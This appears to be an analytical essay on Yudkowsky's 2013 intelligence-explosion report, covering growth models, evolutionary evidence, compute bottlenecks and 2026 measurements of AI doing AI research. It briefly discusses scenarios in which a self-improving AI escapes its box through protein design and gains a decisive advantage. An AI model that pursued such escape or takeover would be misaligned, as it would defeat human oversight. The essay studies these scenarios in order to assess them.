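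Yudkowsky applied this to Moore's law. He had once asked Ray Kurzweil why his chart continued the same trend past the point where a $1,000 computer would be a billion times as powerful as a human brain. Kurzweil answered that superintelligent machines would keep the trend going. Yudkowsky thought this reversed cause and effect, for the reason he had given Hanson in 2008. Minds running a million times faster would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds, and he saw no reason they would still need eighteen months to double the power of their chips.

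The Lucas critique is a reason to distrust a trend when its causes change, but it does not predict what will replace the trend. The Phillips curve did not shift in the direction policymakers had hoped.

For illustration, Yudkowsky worked out a speed explosion of the kind Solomonoff had described. If the researchers run on the chips they improve and need 18 months for the first doubling, their speed becomes infinite after

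18 + 9 + 4.5 + 2.25 + … = 36 months

The continuous version is the equation

y′ = e^y

where y is the researchers' subjective time, t is calendar time, and y′ is the speed at which the researchers think. Its solution is y = −ln(c − t), with c fixed by the starting point, so the speed is 1/(c − t) and goes to infinity when t reaches c. With the same eighteen-month doubling this takes about 26 months instead of 36, because the researchers no longer wait for a doubling to finish before they speed up.

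Yudkowsky did not believe the figure. He had liked the argument at seventeen, but by 2013 he expected better algorithms to matter far more than speed, and noted that humans dominate Earth without having the fastest neurons. The speed of a single processor had also nearly stopped rising after 2004. He expected an AI trying to improve quickly to rewrite its code or take over existing machines before waiting for new hardware to be made. He kept only the qualitative point that faster researchers should make progress faster than the old trend.

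*Response to Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), a blog post, objects that the researchers behind Moore's law became more capable as their education, software and computers improved, so the historical curve already includes some of the feedback. A LessWrong reader raised the same bottlenecks that weaken Muehlhauser and Salamon's footnote, leftover human work and the building of factories. If 6 of the 18 months are thinking and 12 are construction that cannot be hurried, only the thinking time halves with each doubling. The doublings then take 18, 15, 13.5 and 12.75 months, approaching 12, so computing speed never becomes infinite.

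### The evidence from human evolution

Yudkowsky relied mainly on his 2008 argument from human ancestry, adding dates to it. About 3.2 million years separate his marker for *Australopithecus* from *Homo erectus*, and only 1.8 million separate *Homo erectus* from *Homo sapiens*, so the later step shows no sign of diminishing returns. He granted that three named fossils make a crude scale, and also pointed to brain sizes, tools and campfires, which he thought showed progress at a steady or slightly rising rate.

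Yudkowsky also made an argument from brain size, which he offered on LessWrong as a sample of what was new in the report. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. If a mutation let it do the same thinking on 19%, and further thinking brought little benefit, natural selection would favour using the saved energy elsewhere and the brain would shrink. Our ancestors' brains grew instead, and ours are about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Economists call this pattern the Jevons paradox. More efficient lamps, for example, can raise total spending on lighting because people then want more light. By this argument, better brain algorithms must have made extra brain tissue more valuable. Yudkowsky acknowledged that the argument doesn't show how much intelligence extra neurons add. He also allowed that the returns may have levelled off recently, since Neanderthals may have had larger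 brains than modern humans.

Someone who believes in diminishing returns can reply that selection on brains became much stronger along the way, so that a short interval hides a great deal of effort. Hawks and colleagues had reported in 2007 that the rate of human genetic change may have risen a hundredfold since farming began. Yudkowsky answered with two results from population genetics. A mutation that gives its bearers a fitness advantage s has a probability of about 2s of spreading through the whole population, and when it does spread, it takes about

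2 ln(N) / s

generations, where N is the size of the population. For s = 0.03 and N = 500,000, that is 875 generations and a 6% chance. Cut the advantage to 0.003 and it becomes 8,750 generations and 0.6%. If the gains from each new mutation had fallen steeply, evolution would have slowed almost to a halt, however much selection favoured brains.

But s measures surviving offspring, not thinking ability. In a winner-take-all contest for a mate or the leadership of a band, a tiny gain in intelligence may bring a large gain in fitness. Yudkowsky conceded this for sexual selection but thought it would take a "baroque" reading of the fossils to infer diminishing returns from it. His own account leaves more room for diminishing returns than that. He argued that selection on brains grew stronger because humans increasingly competed with each other by wits, and a small lead can bring the largest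 fitness gains in such contests.

The evidence is also subject to a selection effect. Only planets where intelligence evolved have anyone to study their history, so ours might make a very improbable process look easy. To answer this worry, Yudkowsky drew on an analysis by Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. If many burglars each have five hours to pick five locks, and each lock takes ten hours or more on average, the few who succeed will have spent about the same time on each lock, however much the locks differ in difficulty. By the same reasoning, very improbable steps in evolution should lie far apart in Earth's history. The few million years since *Australopithecus*, the period Yudkowsky relied on most, are too short to contain one.

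The harder step is from evolution to AI. Yudkowsky took it in words, but a simple model shows what it involves. Let c be the total optimization applied so far and I the intelligence it has produced. Natural selection pushes at a steady rate p, so c = pt, and a steady fossil record suggests I = ac, with a constant. An AI does its own pushing. If it pushes in proportion to its intelligence, then

dc/dt = bI, and so dI/dt = abI

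which is exponential growth. The world economy grows exponentially too. Whether the result is combustion or explosion depends on the doubling time, ln 2 / (ab), and the fossils say nothing about b, the rate at which a mind of given intelligence improves minds. Returns that rose with each improvement would give faster than exponential growth, but Yudkowsky himself thought that stronger selection could account for the apparent acceleration.

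To argue that an AI would improve minds quickly, he compared engineers with evolution. One small improvement takes evolution 875 generations, or about 22,000 years at 25 years a generation, while a programmer can design a mechanism with hundreds of interacting parts in a day. Engineers can also plan ahead, which natural selection cannot do. It has produced a freely rotating wheel only a handful of times, because a half-finished wheel is useless. He reasoned that whatever was easy for evolution should be easier for engineers. Humans and chimpanzees share most of their brain architecture, so he would be astonished if engineers took eighty years to build an AI at the level of *Homo erectus* and then another ninety to reach the human level.

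He admitted that this was a probabilistic judgment, because a curve can be lower than evolution's at every point and still have a different shape. Evolution provides no curve for comparison above the human level, so there he relied on signs that the human design is poor, such as most people's inability to multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. He also knew of no reason for the difficulty to rise sharply just above that level.

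### Gains that come only once

Human achievements such as the Moon landing look like an enormous return on a modest change from chimpanzee brains. Yudkowsky discussed at length the objection that most of this return came from crossing two thresholds that can't be crossed again. Language let knowledge build up across people and centuries, and general reasoning let people grasp ideas, such as algebra, that a chimpanzee cannot represent at all. If these thresholds account for the difference, a better brain than ours would not bring a comparable gain.

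He replied that humans may have only just crossed the language threshold, since people pass on skills through years of slow teaching, whereas AIs might copy them directly. He then raised an objection to his own reply, that going from no accumulation of knowledge to 1% might matter far more than going from 1% to 99%. His counterexample was the printing press, which seemed to bring larger returns than writing had, even though it only made an existing ability cheaper.

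He found the objection weaker for general reasoning. Some people never understand linear algebra, and following the steps on paper would not change that, even though a person with endless time and paper could in principle work through any computation by hand. A LessWrong reader whose stroke had damaged their working memory reported that they could still manage simple problems but not a second level of indirection, and that their ability suddenly improved when they reinvented the idea of a list two weeks into recovery. So how much a mind can hold at once still matters on our side of the threshold, at least up to the normal human amount.

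Yudkowsky ended up "extremely skeptical" that all the big thresholds lie in the past, since AIs might be able to rewrite their own code or expand onto new hardware. That is a reasonable bet, but it doesn't restore the comparison with chimpanzees as evidence. If language accounts for most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees, we can't use that difference to tell how much a better brain helps.

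### Slow experiments

A fast mind may also have to wait for equipment and experiments. Doubling the speed at which astronomers think would, in Yudkowsky's words, make them "twice as frustrated about telescope time", and particle physicists wait years for accelerators. Mathematicians are limited mostly by how fast they can think. Yudkowsky argued that most research is closer to mathematics than to astronomy, because most laboratories close at night, while nobody would leave a large telescope idle. Closed laboratories are only limited evidence for this, since cell cultures keep growing after the staff go home.

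If instruments were the bottleneck, an AI would work on building better ones. That would still take longer than rewriting code, and Yudkowsky accepted that the delay could keep growth slow, as the late neutrons did, but he doubted this would last. An AI in the twenty-first century would start with large amounts of existing data and could order work from laboratories by email. He pictured a civilization thinking at high speed behind a slow internet connection, with a strong incentive to find a faster one.

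Yudkowsky's scenario for an AI escaping its box relied on protein folding, and several LessWrong readers asked whether that problem was NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. Yudkowsky answered that cells fold proteins all the time, so they cannot be solving an NP-hard problem, though he conceded that small cases of such problems are solvable. The better objection was that an AI would face the reverse problem of finding a protein that does a particular job, which could be hard even if folding is easy. One reply was that evolution finds better proteins by changing one building block at a time, which could not work if the search had no regularity. This makes useful designs plausible but leaves open how many rounds of laboratory testing they would need.

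### More minds, faster minds or better minds

Given a fixed amount of computing power, an AI project could run more minds, larger ones, faster ones or better-designed ones. Yudkowsky ranked the returns as

quantity < (size, speed) < quality

Speed ranks above quantity because some work has to happen in order, so many slow processors cannot always imitate a fast one, while a fast one can imitate many slow ones. Size ranks above quantity because a brain split into ten parts that can barely communicate does no better than an intact one on any problem and much worse on many. Quality ranks first because no number of chimpanzees can do a human's intellectual work. He called the argument about size "considerable handwaving", and the whole ranking is informal.

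His main example for quantity was the 1999 chess game Kasparov versus The World. More than 50,000 people played Kasparov over the internet, with about 5,000 voting on a typical move and several strong young players coordinating them. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves. By Yudkowsky's count, the World team had roughly 10¹⁸ synapses to Kasparov's 10¹⁴. He later added a correction that Kasparov had been reading the World team's forum during the game, which let him see the team's reasoning without revealing his own. Yudkowsky said this weakened the evidence substantially.

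A LessWrong reader suggested that teams of two, three and four rated players would measure the effect better than one match against a champion. Another participant guessed that groups of up to about five people scale fairly well, but that the losses become severe with hundreds or thousands. One explanation in the comments for part of the loss was that the next player to join a team of 5,000 mostly examines moves that others have already considered.

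Yudkowsky's larger example was science. The number of scientists had risen steeply, yet he doubted that the world changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. He blamed bureaucracy and the slow exchange of ideas by speech, both of which copies of an AI could avoid, though he admitted that the sociology of science was not his field. He also mentioned another explanation that fits the same facts, which is that discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out. In that case an AI would face the same rising difficulty, and the poor returns on extra scientists would be evidence for smaller returns on reinvestment.

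The ranking was also a criticism of Hanson, whose economy of copied human minds grows mainly by adding more copies. Hanson replied to the draft that leaving a factor out of a model does not mean treating it as negligible, and that nearly every model leaves out something important. Yudkowsky agreed, but argued that Hanson's estimate was too low because it omitted faster, larger and better-designed minds, which would all increase growth. Omitting those factors does lower the estimate, but whether it was too low overall also depends on what else the model omitted, including obstacles that would slow growth.

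### Readers in 2013

Yudkowsky hoped that economists would take up the problem, and MIRI set up a small mailing list for technical discussion. Many early comments on LessWrong were about the writing. The draft opened with an account of how Good had anglicised his name, and Yudkowsky moved it to a footnote after complaints. One reader thought most of the draft read like a blog post and might put off newcomers who expected a research paper. Another thought a competent technical writer could cut it heavily and have it ready for submission in a week.

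Hanson and Yudkowsky reprinted the report in the ebook of their debate. The sceptical blogger at Econlib made two objections that bear on it. The first was that people with high IQs do not make themselves cleverer, even those who study intelligence for a living. Yudkowsky would have agreed, since his case depends on minds that can redesign themselves, which people cannot do. The second was that self-reinforcing processes eventually level off, and the blogger expected each gain in intelligence to be smaller than the last. Chain reactions do level off, including those in bombs, but an AI could far exceed human ability before its gains levelled off, even if each was smaller than the last.

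## Questions left open in 2013 and the evidence since

The 2013 report closes with a plan for replacing informal arguments, including its own, with models that other people could check. Yudkowsky divided the work into three steps:

1. Take one person's position at a time and rewrite it as growth curves that give output as a function of investment. State which curves that person thinks history has ruled out, and how regular the person expects the others to be.
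2. Put all the positions into one format, with a table of which assumptions lead to which outcomes and which historical facts make trouble for them.
3. Start from a range of curves wide enough to include something like the truth, give simpler curves more weight, update on the historical record, and calculate a probability for any question about the explosion.

He thought the whole plan would take a doctoral thesis or a funded team and would yield only a handful of crude answers. He expected one answer to be that AI would go FOOM, and admitted that if a trustworthy-looking model gave a different result, he would probably expect to find a mistake in it. He did not expect any model to predict when AI would arrive. Later researchers have come closest to carrying out the plan on the question of returns.

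### Returns on software research

Katja Grace, who had helped with the research for Yudkowsky's report, published *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* for MIRI later in 2013. Grace gathered records of progress in logic solvers, chess and Go programs, factoring large numbers, physics simulation, scheduling and similar optimization problems, and machine learning. Gains from better algorithms were roughly 50 to 100% as large as gains from better hardware, and came mostly in small steps that looked fairly smooth over several years. These records show how fast software improved, but the returns on research also depend on how much research the improvements required.

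Later estimates take that cost into account with a model that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995. Let A be the quality of software, for example how much work it gets out of a given computer, and let R be the research that goes into it. Software then improves at the rate

Ȧ = θA^(1−β)R^λ

where θ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra progress comes from doing more research at once, and is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder software becomes to improve as it gets better. Suppose now that AI does the research, so that R grows in proportion to A. With the constant of proportionality absorbed into θ, the growth rate is

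Ȧ/A = θA^(λ−β)

Each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before, so growth accelerates if λ/β is above 1 and slows if it is below 1.

| λ | β | λ/β | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Improvement in A needed for tenfold faster growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 115% | none is enough |
| 1.2 | 1 | 1.2 | 87% | 100,000-fold |
| 1.25 | 1 | 1.25 | 84% | 10,000-fold |
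| 0.4 | 0.32 | 1.25 | 95% | 3 trillion-fold |

If the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes 87% as long, an infinite number of doublings fit into less than eight years. Physical limits would stop the series, as they would stop Solomonoff's.

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, compared ways of measuring λ/β. They got about 0.25 for the productivity of the US economy between 1948 and 2014. Software looks much more favourable to an explosion. *GATE* (2025), a model of the economic effects of AI automation, puts their estimates for software, in fields including computer vision and computer chess, at around 1.25.

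The uncertainty is large enough to cover both outcomes. *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, which the research group Forethought published in 2025, used a central value of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. The range is so wide partly because nobody knows which research to count. Erdil and colleagues pointed out that for computer chess, it could be the people working on the leading programs or everyone in the world who writes game-playing software. The narrower group can grow much faster from its smaller base, which makes the returns look worse. The US figures are no more certain, since the data could not rule out that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity.

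Even if the ratio is right, when software and research both grow exponentially, the data give the ratio of λ to β but hardly any information about either one separately. For estimating them separately, the 67 years of US data were worth only about three independent observations. The last two rows of the table both have a ratio of 1.25 (the last row uses the default values in *GATE*), but growth becomes ten times faster after a 10,000-fold improvement in one and a 3 trillion-fold improvement in the other. An estimate above 1 is therefore evidence that software progress could speed itself up, but it doesn't show whether the result would look like an explosion to anyone living through it.

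### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

Thorstad is sceptical of the claim that fast growth could last until machines were orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He considers it an extraordinary claim that needs correspondingly strong evidence, and cites world population as a cautionary example. Population grew exponentially or faster for much of the twentieth century, and a 1960 model predicted that it would reach infinity by 2026, but demographers now expect it to level off at around 11 billion.

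He also argues that good ideas in AI get harder to find, just as fish get harder to catch once the easy ones are gone. His main example from computing is Moore's law, which held from 1971 to 2014 even though the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold. This example supports his argument less than it seems to, because chip capacity doubled about 21 times while research effort rose eighteen-fold, or about four doublings. That gives a λ/β of about 5. Ideas did get harder to find, so β is above zero, but chips improved much faster than research effort grew. If the chips had been doing the research, the growing difficulty of finding ideas would not have stopped progress from accelerating.

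Thorstad's most serious objection is that better chips or software would not make proportionally better researchers. He cites evidence that exponential increases in computing power have brought at best linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. If an AI's research ability grew only with the logarithm of A, the model's growth rate would eventually fall toward zero for any positive β.

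Part of this evidence depends on the choice of scale, as Hutter worried about measures of intelligence. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so each gain of 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds by ten. The better reply is that the feedback loop can work without more intelligent researchers. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers of the same ability, and R doubles. How much they achieve together depends on λ, and Yudkowsky himself ranked extra minds as the least valuable kind of investment.

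Thorstad adds that physical limits will slow hardware progress, since new chip factories cost billions of dollars and transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. That slowdown matters less for an AI that improves its software on existing chips, at least until the software approaches its own limits. He also allows that the growing difficulty of finding ideas may not severely threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. A hard takeoff needs more progress than that, but it could end far short of the growth he disputes and still be too fast for people to respond to.

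### Experiments that need computing power

A single bottleneck, in Thorstad's view, would be enough to slow the whole process. In AI research the likeliest one is computing power, because researchers have to train models to find out whether their ideas work. Suppose that research input combines thinking L with computing power for experiments E as

R = L^a · E^(1−a)

and that L grows with A while E stays fixed. The condition for acceleration then changes from λ/β > 1 to aλ/β > 1. With a ratio of 1.25, thinking would need a weight a above 0.8. If experiments are a strict bottleneck, so that extra thinking is useless without extra computing power, R stays constant. Software then keeps improving, but ever more slowly, however high λ/β is.

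The estimate of 1.25 may be too high for this reason. Erdil and colleagues warned that a study of software progress may miss the contribution of growing computing power. Researchers then get credit for improvements that came partly from bigger experiments, and an AI with a fixed number of chips could not repeat those improvements.

One reply is that better researchers choose better experiments. Another is that better software lets each experiment use less computing power, so the same chips can run more of them and E grows along with A. This second reply works for experiments on small models, but it fails if researchers have to test ideas on models as large as the best current ones, because those keep growing too. Whitfill and Wu tested this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024. In their basic model,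 thinking could easily replace computing power. When they allowed for the growing size of the largest models, the two became complements, so more of one was of limited use without the other. The answer depends on how much researchers can learn about a large model from small experiments, which Whitfill and Wu could not determine from their data.

Yudkowsky replied more generally in 2013 that an intelligent agent looks for ways around whatever is slowing it down, whereas a uranium pile does not push the control rod back out. This is a good reason not to treat today's bottlenecks as permanent, but it doesn't show that a way around them exists or that an AI would find it quickly.

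### Algorithms and hardware

In 2013 Yudkowsky wrote that AI had always been mostly about software, and called it pointless to predict AI from Moore's law. But he added that somebody with money might "throw an unprecedented amount of computing power at AI algorithms" that scale at least partly. He compared this to adding uranium bricks to a pile, because extra hardware makes every software improvement more valuable. That could lift k above 1 without any new idea.

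AI developers did use unprecedented amounts of computing power. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the computing power used in notable training runs had grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, while better algorithms cut the amount needed for a given level of performance about threefold a year. Measured in doublings, algorithms contributed about 73% as much as computing power, which is within the range Grace had found in 2013. Improvements made after the main training, such as better prompting and the use of tools, may have added another factor of three a year, according to an informal estimate from the AI company Anthropic. If those improvements count as software, software would have contributed more than computing power.

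Neither factor clearly dominated, which fits what Yudkowsky allowed for better than what he emphasized. He was also describing an AI already improving itself, which he expected would find it quicker to rewrite its code than to wait for new chips. The record of people building AI with ever larger budgets is only indirect evidence about such an AI.

### How capable must the first AI be?

Good's argument for an explosion started with a machine better than people at everything. Yudkowsky thought this was far more than necessary, since natural selection produced human intelligence without any understanding, through perhaps 10³⁰ to 10⁴⁰ organisms. Computer scientists search far more intelligently than natural selection does but have tried far fewer designs. He saw a wide gap between the two, and thought an AI within it, less intelligent than a computer scientist, might start an explosion by testing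 many more ideas and immediately using each success.

His upper limit was an AI as able as John von Neumann, running fast and in many copies. If that could not build something better than itself, people could not either. His median guess was that an explosion needs much more than an improved optimizing compiler but significantly less than a fast von Neumann. He admitted the guess came mostly from ignorance. He also described a less dramatic possibility, that an AI is no use for improving AI until it can do real computer science, just as mice would do no better than chance at redesigning mice. People would have to do most of the work until then.

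By 2026 AI was doing some AI research itself. In September of that year, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed ways to track how much. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), gives the details. Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its work records for July 2026 and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Its AI model, Claude, examined how people and AI had done the work, and a separate Claude evaluator rated it on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude led about 26% of the work by August, up from under 1% in February. Leading meant doing most of a task from general instructions while people supervised. Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

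This is a large change in six months, even though Claude both did the work and judged it. But a share of the work doesn't measure a gain in speed. By the bottleneck calculation in Muehlhauser and Salamon's footnote, a company that cut the time spent on 26% of its research to zero would work only 1.35 times as fast. AI also helps with the other 74%, so the real gain could be larger. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast.

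Claude also seems to be getting better at the choices that direct research. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal Anthropic experiment in which Claude proposed the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The amount of code Claude writes is a poorer guide to this ability. In a LessWrong discussion of a post by Thomas Kwa, one participant reported that faster coding let people test more product ideas, but they found good ones about as often as before.

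Outside checks have been difficult. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, reviewed an earlier risk report by Anthropic and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small. METR also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that research could speed up substantially before it was fully automated. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on much better access to the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and much of that evidence was open to several interpretations.

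The share of tasks that AI leads is not a measure of k, so these figures don't directly test the guess about von Neumann. They do count against a more specific prediction in the 2013 report. Yudkowsky expected a self-improving AI either to get stuck without outside help or to enter a fast intelligence explosion, with perhaps only a narrow range of possibilities in between. From February to August 2026, people and AI improved AI together, and the AI's part grew quickly while people still supervised all of it. That looks more like his scenario in which humans push the improvement along, though it could still end in either of the outcomes he predicted.

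### One project or many

The 2013 report describes two extreme forms of takeoff, which restate the 2008 dispute over whether improvements would spread. Yudkowsky listed features that could occur in other combinations:

| | Extremely local | Extremely global |
|---|---|---|
| AI designs | Too different for projects to trade parts | Similar enough to trade skills and code |
| Leading projects | Few, and secretive | Many, and keen to sell what they find |
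| Main source of improvement | One AI's breakthrough and its work on itself | The whole economy of AIs, and published research |
| Effect of more hardware | One AI expands and keeps a single set of goals | Large AIs split into parts with goals of their own |
| The leader's advantage | Grows enormously near the end | Stays small, because others catch up cheaply |

He leaned towards the local scenario, mainly because he expected high returns. Open-source chess programs, which improved faster because their developers shared ideas, had made him take the global scenario more seriously.

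Competition between AI companies was close in 2026. In the Arena ranking, where people vote on which of two AI answers is better, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found four companies within 25 points of each other in March. Anthropic had 1,503 points, xAI 1,495, Google 1,494 and OpenAI 1,481. By the usual chess rating formula, Anthropic would win about 53% of comparisons with OpenAI. The Chinese company DeepSeek, at 1,424, would win nearly 39% against Anthropic. The best closed model was 3.3% ahead of the best model that anyone could download, up from 0.5% in August 2024.

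These rankings favour Hanson's view so far, but they compare products by people's preferences and do not measure progress in automating research. Secrecy was closer to the local scenario. For example, Anthropic explained its redactions to METR as "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

Close competition at present growth rates is also weak evidence about what would happen at much higher ones. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a project that is a week ahead has software about 2% better than its rival's. If software became twice as good every day, a week's lead would make it 128 times better. Rivals might copy faster too, with AI to help them, so the lead might shrink from a week to a day. The outcome depends on whether copying speeds up as much as research does, and nobody can infer that from a ranking made in a slower period. For this reason Yudkowsky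 treated locality as largely a consequence of the returns, and some estimates of those returns are still above 1 and others below it.

### Protein folding as a milestone

In the 2013 scenario, an AI that could predict protein structures would be close to building molecular machinery, and then to gaining a decisive material advantage. Yudkowsky used protein structure prediction as the threshold that a self-improving AI would try to reach by rewriting its code.

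AlphaFold 2, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, largely solved the prediction problem for single proteins in 2020. In that year's international test it scored a median of about 92 out of 100, close to the accuracy of laboratory measurements. DeepMind had trained it on structures that biologists had worked out over decades of experiments. It had no general intelligence, did not redesign itself, and did not lead to the kind of nanotechnology Yudkowsky described. It also did not solve the reverse problem of designing a protein for a particular job, which LessWrong readers had raised in 2013.

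AlphaFold is therefore evidence against treating protein folding as a warning sign. It is much weaker evidence against the claim that a vastly superhuman AI could build such machinery, because Yudkowsky had also allowed for other routes and AlphaFold was nothing like the AI he had in mind.

The episode also bears on locality. In his global scenario, nobody can solve 90% of the protein problem before somebody else can solve 88%. AlphaFold 2 was far ahead of every other entry in the 2020 test, which fits the local scenario. But by the following summer, David Baker's group at the University of Washington had built on ideas that DeepMind had presented and published a program that came close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy.
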